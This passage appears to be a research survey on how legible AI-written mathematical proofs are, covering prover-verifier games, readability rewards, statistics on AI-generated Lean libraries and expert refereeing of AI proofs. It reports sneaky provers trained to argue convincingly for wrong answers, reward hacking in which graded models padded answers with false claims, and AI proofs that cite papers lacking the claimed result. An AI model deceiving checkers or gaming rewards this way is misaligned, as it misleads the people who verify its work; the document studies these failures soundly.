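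This is fairly good evidence that training against a small model can make solutions easier for people to check quickly. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the main trial included no solutions from the sneaky prover. The finding that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions comes from a pilot with 10 trainers, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, since the trainers may have been learning or tiring. The main trial also had a time limit. Somebody with an hour and a calculator could surely check most grade-school solutions, however garbled, so the trial measured how fast people can check solutions rather than whether they can check them at all.

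The helpful prover was much more accurate than the untrained model but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. From Kirchner and colleagues' graphs, Kim and Lee estimate accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. The 20-point gap depends partly on when training stopped. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have used an earlier version of the correctness-only model, which was less accurate but wrote solutions that were easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose that version.

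Kirchner and colleagues also suspected that the gap was too large partly because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Mathematicians do their rough work separately from the write-up. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to write up the solution.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee ran this experiment in 2026. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution. It too has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make it convincing. The sneaky translator sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A small verifier scores both, and the rounds alternate much as before. Kim and Lee proved a similar equilibrium theorem, in which the faithful translator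 always keeps the solver's answer, even when it is wrong.

The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that Meta released in 2023, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Training used 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models, and ran for eight rounds. On 1,024 test problems Kim and Lee found the following accuracies:

| Model | Correct answers |
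|---|---|
| Llama-2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, and the difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is one problem in the test. On these figures, the legibility tax has almost disappeared.

The translator had little chance to lose accuracy, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and required it to end with that answer. Copying one number was enough to count as faithful, so the 99.8% figure doesn't show that the translator preserved the solver's reasoning or that its own reasoning supports the answer.

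One of Kim and Lee's samples asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver worked out that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version gave 42 for yesterday, 126 for today and 168 as the answer, without the addition. It is shorter than the solver's version, but a reader has to supply the missing step. This is a single example and the step is easy, but in a research paper a missing step might take a week to fill in.

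Kim and Lee did not test the translator's solutions on human readers. They judged from samples that the solutions became shorter and better structured, so their experiment shows that the rewriting preserved accuracy but doesn't measure any gain in legibility.

The 22.3% for the ordinary game also needs careful interpretation. Kim and Lee changed several details of Kirchner and colleagues' method, partly to speed it up, and stopped at round four because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They also suggest that the gap may arise because their single prover had to start writing the checkable solution immediately, whereas the translator could see the solver's rough working. If the single prover could also work in rough first, and the verifier saw only the final version, some or most of the gap might disappear. Until someone runs that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the tax comes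 from rewarding checkability and how much from not letting the prover work in rough first.

A translator requires extra computation. Kim and Lee allowed it as much text as the solver, so it at most doubles the amount of writing. That would be well worth it for an important theorem.

For proofs, it may not matter that "faithful" doesn't cover reasoning. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a valid proof, which may differ completely from the one the solver found. But someone has to check the translator's proof separately, because the solver's success is no evidence that the translator's steps are valid.

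### Milder rewards for readability

Other developers have trained models to meet less demanding goals than checkability, usually with a smaller loss in performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek-AI rewarded only for correct answers and a fixed layout. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.

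To measure the effect of this reward, DeepSeek-AI trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, language mixing got steadily worse. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The full R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a little above R1-Zero, but their training differed in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about the reward. Language consistency is also a modest goal, because an argument can be entirely in English and still be garbled.

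The loss in accuracy seems to depend on the language. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward from a small multilingual model raised its accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that making models reason in the user's language lowers accuracy. According to a summary in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), the loss is greatest for languages with little training data. Models presumably reason best in the languages they have seen most. If so, some of this loss reflects poor command of a language and is unrelated to clarity.

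A more demanding reward tests whether another model can use the reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a smaller model finish it. The larger model earned a reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a model trained this way got 77.0% right, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training on correct answers. The extra reward increased computation per training step by about 7%, but the model needed fewer steps, so total computation was lower.

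The same method did worse on Llama-3.1-8B, which got 45.0% right with the reward and 50.0% without it. (When each version answered 64 times and its most common answer counted, the version trained with the reward did better, 63.4% to 59.8%.) So whether the reward raises or lowers accuracy varies between models. The reward also differs from legibility, because reasoning that helps someone continue a solution needn't help them find an error in it. A model could even earn the reward by stating the answer early for the smaller model to copy.

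Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a written solution contains enough to determine its answer. They deleted the answer and asked another model to work it out from the reasoning, once with the original question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts agreed. Rewarding only correct answers during training made reasoning less sufficient in 17 of 40 kinds of puzzle. In one kind, which involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

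Adding a reward for sufficiency reversed the decline and left accuracy about the same. The reward still worked under a stricter test that deleted restatements of the question, so the model wasn't just copying the question into its reasoning. But Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, because a solution can pass without including every necessary step. They also used a strong model to read the solutions and ran no trial with people.

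Comparisons between finished models suggest that more accurate models tend to write less readable reasoning, though the relationship is weak. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models partial solutions from 12 openly available reasoning models. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. Models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so this doesn't show that making a given model more helpful would reduce its accuracy.

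*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) trained models on several kinds of written reasoning and asked people to rate how easy each kind was to follow. Models learned most from DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, which people rated hardest to follow, and least from reasoning generated by a conventional program, which people found clearest. This supports separating the rough working from the write-up, since a model could learn from the rough working and show people the write-up.

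### Rewards for the quality of written proofs

Most of these experiments used problems whose answer is a number or a short expression. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded whole proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians first graded a sample of AI-written proofs of competition problems, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers trained a verifier model to imitate these grades, then used its grades to reward a proof-writing model. This method did not require reference proofs or final answers.

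A verifier trained only on grades can be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right grade even if the flaws it reports don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. This raised the checking model's average quality score for the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof-writer must also grade its own work. Its total reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0 and the self-assessment gives it 0 and describes the flaws accurately, the total reward is 0.24. If the self-assessment instead rates the proof as perfect, the total reward is 0. Accurate self-assessments help human readers check a proof because they can start where it is weak.

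The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Human experts marked its proofs. A system rewarded for rigour can therefore perform well. Shao and colleagues did not measure the reward's effect against another way of training the same model, so their results can't be used to estimate a legibility tax.

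Their reward also differs from a prover-verifier game in its verifier, which is a version of the same model as the proof-writer. Each round of training starts the proof-writer from the verifier. A step that this verifier accepts without explanation may not be obvious to a person. The penalty for omitted details should push the proof-writer to include more detail, but only as much as an equally capable reader needs.

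Rewarding fuller writing can also encourage longer answers with more errors. In *QED-Nano*, a small model trained with a similar grader wrote longer output as its scores rose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a worse case outside mathematics, where the grader used a checklist. The model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones, because most of the checklist rewarded including content and too little of it penalized mistakes. A more accurate grader did not solve this, since the fault was in the checklist. DeepSeekMath-V2's grading avoids the crudest form of the problem because one fatal error reduces a proof's grade to 0, whatever else it contains.

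### Whether a Lean check could replace a known answer

Both prover-verifier games depend on known answers, which open problems lack. The games use these answers first to label solutions as correct or incorrect for the verifier, and then to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on solved problems would keep writing legibly on unsolved ones, but they trained on a single set of problems and did not test this.

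Lean's kernel seems an obvious substitute because it can check a formal proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, and developers already use it in training. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes combining a reward for the whole proof with a reward for each command in it, where every command after the first error counts as wrong. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan and colleagues (2026) say Lean's verdict is easy to obtain at scale, but note that a model learns nothing from a hard problem if every attempt fails. Language models are not yet a good replacement for Lean as a judge. When Ulusan and colleagues paired correct Lean proofs with incorrect variants, the best model scored only 59.8% at telling which was better.

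The kernel checks Lean code, but people want to read prose. In the grade-school games, a sneaky solution is easy to label because it ends in a wrong number. A flawed prose proof of a true theorem is harder to label because it ends in the same conclusion as a valid one. If a solver proves the theorem in Lean and a translator writes it up, the kernel's approval shows that the theorem is true, but not that the write-up is valid. Expert graders or a trained verifier like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 would probably still have to label the prose.

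Labels made automatically from Lean proofs could be wrong. One could take a proof that the kernel accepts, damage a copy so that the kernel rejects it, and translate both into prose. But a capable translator might repair the damaged proof, and a careless one might introduce errors into the valid one.

Developers could instead skip the prose and reward readable Lean. Lean's kernel doesn't measure readability, so the reward would need a separate measure, and length is the easiest to compute. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs, already has a reward based on length. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it loses one point for each step, so a 10-step proof scores −10. When a step splits the goal into separate parts, only the longest part counts. Other tools shorten finished Lean proofs. Shorter proofs are often better, but a reward based on length would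 score a one-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even higher than a longer proof that shows why.

### How the costs compare

The table puts the measured costs side by side. "Without" means training on correct answers alone.

| Experiment | What the training added | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Who or what judged the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Ordinary prover-verifier game | about 80% | about 60% | Small model in training, people afterwards |
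| Kim and Lee | Ordinary prover-verifier game | 57.0% | 22.3% | Small model |
| Kim and Lee | Separate translator | 57.0% | 56.9% | Small model |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning that a smaller model can finish | 76.2% | 77.0% | Small model |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning that a smaller model can finish | 50.0% | 45.0% | Small model |
| Yu and colleagues | Reasoning that determines the answer | similar | similar | Strong model |
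| *DeepSeek-R1* | Consistent language | similar | similar in mathematics, slightly lower in coding | Word count |

The results range from a loss of about 35 percentage points to a small gain. The two large losses come from the ordinary game, in which a single text has to find the answer and also satisfy a verifier that has trained against attacks. The loss was at most five points when the reward was for something easier or another model did the rewriting. The 20-point loss is therefore not a general estimate of what is lost by making solutions readable. The translator's 0.1 points is not one either, because only Kirchner and colleagues showed that people could check the resulting solutions better.

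The models differ too much for a finer comparison. Kim and Lee's model solved fewer than 10% of their grade-school problems before training. The Qwen model that Lee and colleagues started from is similar in size but newer, and it solved 89.1% of a standard set of such problems before they trained it. A model that can barely do the arithmetic may have little capacity left to explain it, so the tax on a current system could be much smaller, at least on problems this easy.

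The evidence on harder problems is mixed. The reward that Lee and colleagues used helped more on AIME 2024, where it raised accuracy from 11.6% to 14.8%, than on the easier MATH-500. However, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more as problems get harder, which suggests that a rule against mixing might reduce accuracy more on those problems. In Kirchner and colleagues' trial, training on correctness alone impaired people's judgment most on problems the model could not reliably solve, and nearly all open problems in mathematics are of that kind.

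## Measurements of AI-written formal proofs

Researchers now have enough published AI-written Lean code to compare it statistically with human-written code. The largest collection is in OpenAI's October 2026 release, which *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) puts at 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The release's Lean library has 26 million lines, about 11 times as many as Mathlib. Lean's kernel already checks whether such proofs are correct, so researchers compare how the proofs are constructed.

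Most of the comparisons rest on the idea that valuable mathematics is compressible. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, and that it differs from the rest because nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress it. If they are right, a proof that repeats itself and leaves no reusable lemmas is worth less than a compact one, even when both are correct.

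### What needless steps look like

In *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) compared Lean proofs of competition problems from recent AI papers with versions she had cleaned up by hand. One problem, from 1987, is about integers *x* and *y* with *y*² + 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517. Her version has three steps: show that *y*² ≤ 517, conclude that *y* lies between −22 and 22, and check every value. Another problem is about the inequality √(3 − *x*) − √(*x* + 1) > 1/2. Her version depends on one intermediate fact, √(*x* + 1) < 7/4 − 2*x*, which comes from moving √(*x* + 1) to the other side and squaring.

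She found much of one AI-written solution irrelevant. In all the examples up to that point, she also saw models using Lean's automatic routines without exploiting their full strength. A made-up theorem shows both faults:

```
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x + y = 5) (h₂ : x - y = 1) : x = 3 := by
  have h₃ : y = 5 - x := by linarith
  have h₄ : 0 ≤ (x - y)^2 := sq_nonneg (x - y)
  have h₅ : 2 * x = 6 := by linarith
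  linarith
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, and `linarith` is a routine for linear equations and inequalities. The last line alone would be enough, since `linarith` can derive *x* = 3 from the two assumptions. The claim `h₄`, that a square is never negative, is irrelevant to the problem. But `h₅` is what a person would write, because adding the two equations gives 2*x* = 6. A tool that deleted every unnecessary line would also delete `h₅`, even though it explains the answer.

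Macbeth pointed out that developers had trained these systems only to produce proofs and had not rewarded short or good ones. She thought that a little effort might remove the obvious padding.

### Realized compression

Aryal looked for similar faults on a large scale, in 96 projects drawn at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library. The sample was about as many projects as a laptop could compile and contained some 36,000 theorems. Aryal compared it with human-written code from Mathlib and two research projects, one formalizing Carleson's theorem in analysis and the other a result about turning a sphere inside out. Aryal counted the steps in each proof term, the full formal argument that Lean builds from the text of a file and passes to the kernel, as a measure of its size.

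Suppose that a proof with no lemmas takes 100 steps. A 20-step argument that *n*(*n* + 1) is even appears three times, and a 12-step argument that some quantity isn't zero appears twice. Turning the first argument into a lemma saves 40 steps and, by Aryal's count, adds 4 for stating and citing it, which leaves 64. Turning the second into a lemma saves 12 and adds 3, which leaves 55.

Realized compression is the share of this possible saving that the author achieved. Aryal measures savings in powers of 2, so that halving a proof counts as 1. For a whole collection,

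$$\text{realized compression} = \frac{\sum \log_2 (S/A)}{\sum \log_2 (S/G)},$$

where *S* is the size of a proof with every claim written out wherever the author used it, *A* is its size with the author's worthwhile claims stated once, and *G* is its size with every worthwhile repetition stated once. In the example, an author who states only the lemma about *n*(*n* + 1) has *S*/*A* = 100/64 and *S*/*G* = 100/55, and realizes 75% of the saving. An author who states only the other lemma realizes 16%.

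The table gives the results for four collections. The last column shows the share of proofs that would have been smaller if their author had stated no intermediate claims.

| Collection | Realized compression, all proofs | Realized compression, proofs that call no automation | Proofs larger with their claims than without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
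| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing, by Math Inc's AI system | 14% | 33% | 50% |

Comparing only proofs without automation is fairer, because a routine such as `omega` writes its own justification into the proof term, often with much repetition that no author can turn into a lemma. Such routines appear in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of Mathlib's. Among proofs without them, the human research projects come close to Mathlib, so Mathlib's years of polishing probably don't explain OpenAI's lower figure. However, the human sample includes only 11 compiled projects from two efforts.

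The last column measures the opposite fault, stating claims that don't shorten the proof. OpenAI's system left out lemmas that would have shortened its proofs and also added claims that lengthened them. Nearly all the excess came from claims used exactly once. Some of these claims may help a reader, as the example with 2*x* = 6 showed.

These effects are small in absolute terms. By Aryal's averages, removing every claim that lengthens a proof and stating each repeated argument once where that shortens it would cut a typical OpenAI proof by about 10% and a typical Mathlib proof by about 2%. A few proofs would shrink far more. One Mathlib proof, which computes the determinant of an 8-by-8 matrix, would drop from 561,653 steps to 21,052, because an automatic routine wrote out the same argument many times.

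The measure also misses general lemmas, which may be the more important kind, because Aryal counts two arguments as a repetition only if they are identical. If a proof needs *n*(*n* + 1), *m*(*m* + 1) and *k*(*k* + 1) all to be even, a mathematician would prove once that *x*(*x* + 1) is even for every integer *x*, then use that result three times. Aryal's program treats the three separate proofs as different arguments and counts no repetition. So a proof that realizes 100% of its compression could still lack the general lemma that would make it short.

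### First impressions that failed Aryal's controls

Several apparent differences shrank or disappeared when Aryal looked more closely. The median theorem takes 27 steps in an OpenAI project and 18.5 in Mathlib, but most of that gap comes from automation, and the human research projects take 29. OpenAI's proofs also seemed to offer slightly more savings through their own claims, but the difference was no longer significant on proofs without automation. OpenAI's proofs leave 12% of their assumptions unused, compared with 8% in Mathlib, but the human research projects leave 14% unused, so this may be normal for unfinished research code.

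Another early result came from too small a sample. In the first 67 OpenAI projects, lemmas shared between a project's theorems seemed to save more than they do in Mathlib, but with 94 projects the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Aryal also compared the kinds of steps that proofs use, ignoring what the steps are about. OpenAI's mix of steps was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of it. Counting each call to an automatic routine as a single step reduced this to 3.7 times. The same adjustment reduced the figure for human research projects from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within Mathlib's normal variation. OpenAI's proofs may still differ from Mathlib's simply because they are about different mathematics.

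Anthropic's coding agent wrote the software for this analysis at Aryal's direction, so it matters that some of the measurements could be checked against known theorems. One theorem limits how much certain kinds of lemma can save. At first, more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs appeared to exceed that limit, which Aryal traced to errors in the program. After the corrections, every proof in every collection stayed within it.

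### Reuse across whole libraries

Aryal mostly looked inside single proofs, while *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted how the theorems and definitions in a library use one another. It compared Mathlib with two other human-written libraries, CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics, and with four AI-generated ones. The largest AI-generated library, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. *Lean Census* calls a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if an AI tool drafted some of it, so the comparison is as much about human review as about authorship.

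| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Single-use theorems | Text used once | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 29% | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 37% | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 39% | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 34% | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 35% | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 46% | 51% | 18.7% |
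| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 53% | 61% | 37.1% |

An inline claim is a fact that an author proves inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can cite it. All four AI-generated libraries have more inline claims per theorem than any human-written one. Their proofs are also longer, with medians of 22 to 49 tokens (words and symbols of code), compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written libraries.

Reuse separates the AI-generated libraries from the human-written ones much less clearly. "Text used once" is the share of a library's text taken up by theorems and definitions that exactly one other part of the library uses. Atlas and CSLib Frontier have the highest shares, but FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti fall within the range of the human-written libraries, and they have fewer single-use theorems than CSLib and PhysLib. AI-generated libraries therefore don't always contain more theorems that only one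 other result uses.

People also write long proofs full of inline claims when they want only one result. Mathlib's archive of such one-off proofs, which its community writes and reviews, has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. Asher and Pellegrino conclude that a proof's purpose, and not just its authorship, may shape how it looks. Purpose doesn't explain the difference in private declarations, however. These are theorems or definitions that their author has closed to other files, which limits what anyone else can build on. Only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, compared with at least 14% in every AI-generated library.

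Asher and Pellegrino tried several dozen statistics and highlighted those that best showed the differences, so the highlights may exaggerate the overall contrast. They published the full list, including statistics that showed no clear pattern. They have not yet tested whether the numbers improve when somebody tidies a library.

### Compression debt

The largest reported gap in length comes from a December 2026 study of "compression debt", a measure that is high when a proof spells out its whole argument in one place and low when it relies on separate, reusable lemmas. The study compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about 20 times as long. This account comes from Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), a summary that an AI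 model wrote for a news site, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The ratio is much larger than that between Aryal's medians of 27 and 18.5 steps, but those medians cover every theorem in a project, including small supporting ones, while the debt study looked at main results. It is also larger than the informal forecast Buzzard (2026) made earlier in the year in *sloplib*, a discussion among Lean users, where he expected AI-written proofs to be about 10 times as long as necessary.

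The length of a statement is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. OpenAI's agents were working on open problems, while people who formalize a theorem generally start from a published proof that others have already simplified. Some of the factor of 20 may therefore come from the problems rather than the agents' writing. Separating the two effects would require comparing the agents' proofs with people's proofs of the same theorems.

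According to Barlark, both people and AI agents were less likely to build on theorems with more compression debt. Among theorems of a given length, the ones agents built on had as much debt as the ones people built on. Agents thus seem to prefer to use the same kind of theorem as people, even though they write a different kind. If so, developers might be able to use one agent's choice of lemmas to cite as a training signal for another agent's writing. The link between debt and reuse may not be causal, though, because a theorem that completes a project may have a long proof and also give nobody a reason to cite it.

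### How much editing can remove

The debt study also found that later review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent over several years. If AI-written proofs shrank by 5%, a ratio of 20 would become 19. But human proofs have usually had some editing before publication, so they may have less left to cut than AI-written ones.

Automatic trimming tests this more directly. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes a tool that makes small edits to Lean proofs and checks that they still compile. On two sets of competition problems, the tool removed 19.7% and 6.1% of the tokens from proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, an AI system. It removed almost nothing from Mathlib. On eight problems that two other AI systems had both solved, it removed 2.7% of the tokens from Seed-Prover's proofs and 1.2% from AxiomProver's. Either these two systems' proofs contain little of the obvious padding that Macbeth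 found, or they contain padding that small edits can't remove.

Larger rewrites can shorten proofs by much more than the few percent that ordinary maintenance achieves. Aryal mentions a model called ProofOptimizer that more than halves the length of AI-written proofs of competition problems. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis went from 17.5 million lines to about 478,000 within a week.

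A proof's length also depends on what its author can cite. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60 tasks were attempted with and without access to a supporting Lean library. All 360 attempts produced proofs that compiled. In the two groups where the library was expected to help, access to it cut the lines of code by 42% and 59%. In the third group, where the library had no suitable result, the code was 2% longer with access.

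Comparing the same tasks with and without the supporting library gives better evidence of why proofs are long than comparing different libraries does. The result suggests that AI-written proofs of new theorems are long partly because nobody has yet built the theory they need. A person working in the same area without that theory would also have to prove everything from a lower level.

### What length and reuse leave out

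Differences in subject could explain part of almost every one of these gaps. The number of inline claims per theorem varies by a factor of 17 among Mathlib's areas, and Asher and Pellegrino did not adjust for subject. Aryal adjusted for it only when comparing the text of the files. OpenAI's code looked less like Mathlib's in all 17 areas that the two collections share, but 76% of the overall difference in text came from the names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions. Unfamiliar names can slow a reader down, but they don't change the argument.

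Compilation also affected which proofs Aryal could measure. A Lean file often stops working under a newer version of Mathlib, and long proofs break more often than short ones. This excluded 20% of the theorems in Sphere packing and 67% of those in a set of AI-written solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The remaining proofs are probably shorter on average than those in the full collections, so the full collections might compare even less favourably. OpenAI's library did not have this problem, since Aryal used the version of Mathlib it was written for.

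Asher and Pellegrino cite work by Li and colleagues, who had language models re-prove the propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, so the AI and human proofs cover the same subject. The AI proofs go back to definitions and postulates far more often than the human proofs do. That fits the larger studies, because proofs that return to first principles make less use of results already proved.

Even for the same theorem, a shorter proof may not be the more enlightening one. A problem from the 1983 Olympiad asks for a proof that

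$$a^2b(a-b) + b^2c(b-c) + c^2a(c-a) \ge 0$$

whenever *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle. Let *p* = *b* + *c* − *a*, *q* = *c* + *a* − *b* and *r* = *a* + *b* − *c*. All three are positive, because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. In this notation, Macbeth's solution is to take the expression

$$qr(c-a)^2 + rp(a-b)^2 + pq(b-c)^2,$$

which cannot be negative, expand it in terms of *a*, *b* and *c*, and halve it. The result is the left side of the inequality. A reader can check all this in a few minutes and still have no idea how anyone thought of it.

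Macbeth recommends this style, with few steps that each call a standard algorithm, as easy to read, though hard for people to write. Yet a proof in this style might do badly on Aryal's measures, because Aryal's program measures the proof term that the kernel checks rather than the lines a person reads. The routine that expands the expression has to justify its algebra in that term, which could make a two-line proof look long and repetitive.

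To find out whether people understand a proof, researchers have to observe people reading it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, recalls a precedent from software, doctoral research in the 1980s that analysed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained code. A similar study could give mathematicians the long and short versions of one proof and ask them to find a planted error or adapt the argument to a new case. None of these comparisons of Lean code included such a test. The nearest equivalent is still Kirchner and colleagues' timed trial with grade-school problems.

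## Expert checking of AI proofs: First Proof and OpenAI's October 2026 release

In June and October 2026, about 30 mathematicians met to referee AI-written proofs for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Unlike the paid trainers in Kirchner and colleagues' trial, who had 45 seconds per solution, the referees were specialists in the subjects of the proofs and had two days. The organisers wanted to know how good the AI systems were, but the referee reports also record in detail how experts check such proofs and where they get stuck.

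Two days before the October meeting, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. Nobody had assigned referees to them, so mathematicians checked whatever interested them.

### How First Proof chose its problems

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers published ten problems, gave anyone a week to try them, and then released the solutions. Nobody verified how much human help the AI systems had received, and participants settled which answers were correct through online discussion. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the entries properly.

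The second round was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for choosing problems. Each contributor needed a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. Contributors could not discuss their problem with an AI system unless its provider kept no data. They also explained in writing, in advance, what was new in their proof and how hard the problem had been. Another expert then checked each human proof.

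The organisers also had contributors try their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models, which were fairly strong, solved none of the ten remaining problems, so a typical unpublished problem might be easier for AI than these.

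Richard Schwartz's problem shows why the advance statements were useful. A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. Schwartz had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed a variant in which the paper can be distorted in certain ways, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. In his statement, he estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might need years. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three of the four AI systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. One copied his terminology and diagram labels without citing him.

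### How the referees graded the June answers

The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro directly, along with three harnesses, which are programs that call a public model many times and combine or check its work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil (from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). Answers could be up to 12 pages long. A technical fault at OpenAI caused the loss of one ProofCouncil answer, which left 39 answers to grade.

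The problems' authors suggested referees, and three agreed to serve for each problem. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each answer without knowing which system had written it, and gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes.

An answer with a gap needed only minor revisions, rather than major ones, if the referee judged that a specialist could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. This is a sensible working definition of when a flawed proof is good enough, and it is close to what journals do.

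A pass was little evidence that an answer was easy to read. The organisers told referees to give any correct and comprehensible answer a rating of minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. The referees agreed that one of the UCLA answers fell below publication standard, but it passed because its argument was correct.

The table gives the editors' final decisions, which they based on the referees' recommendations.

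| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil therefore had the top score, 6 out of 10. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports the score as "six or seven", presumably because ProofCouncil would probably have solved the problem it lost to the technical fault. Technical faults also affected Momus's run, so its score may understate its ability. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, but only 17 of the 39 answers passed, so the experts had to read more failed answers than successful ones.

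### Where the errors were

The errors tended to be at the hardest step. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI answers often covered routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over difficult ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. One UCLA answer explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's answer to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, was easy to read, but it replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph and citations of well-known but irrelevant works.

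One of the subtlest errors was in ChatGPT's answer to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. The problem was to determine whether the system can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same over time. ChatGPT cited a theorem as though it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. "Almost every" still allows exceptions. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1, so almost every number in that range is irrational, but 1/2 isn't. The difficulty of the problem lay in the exceptions, and ChatGPT's answer had described this as the "key point". All three referees recommended rejection, and the organisers thought that a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

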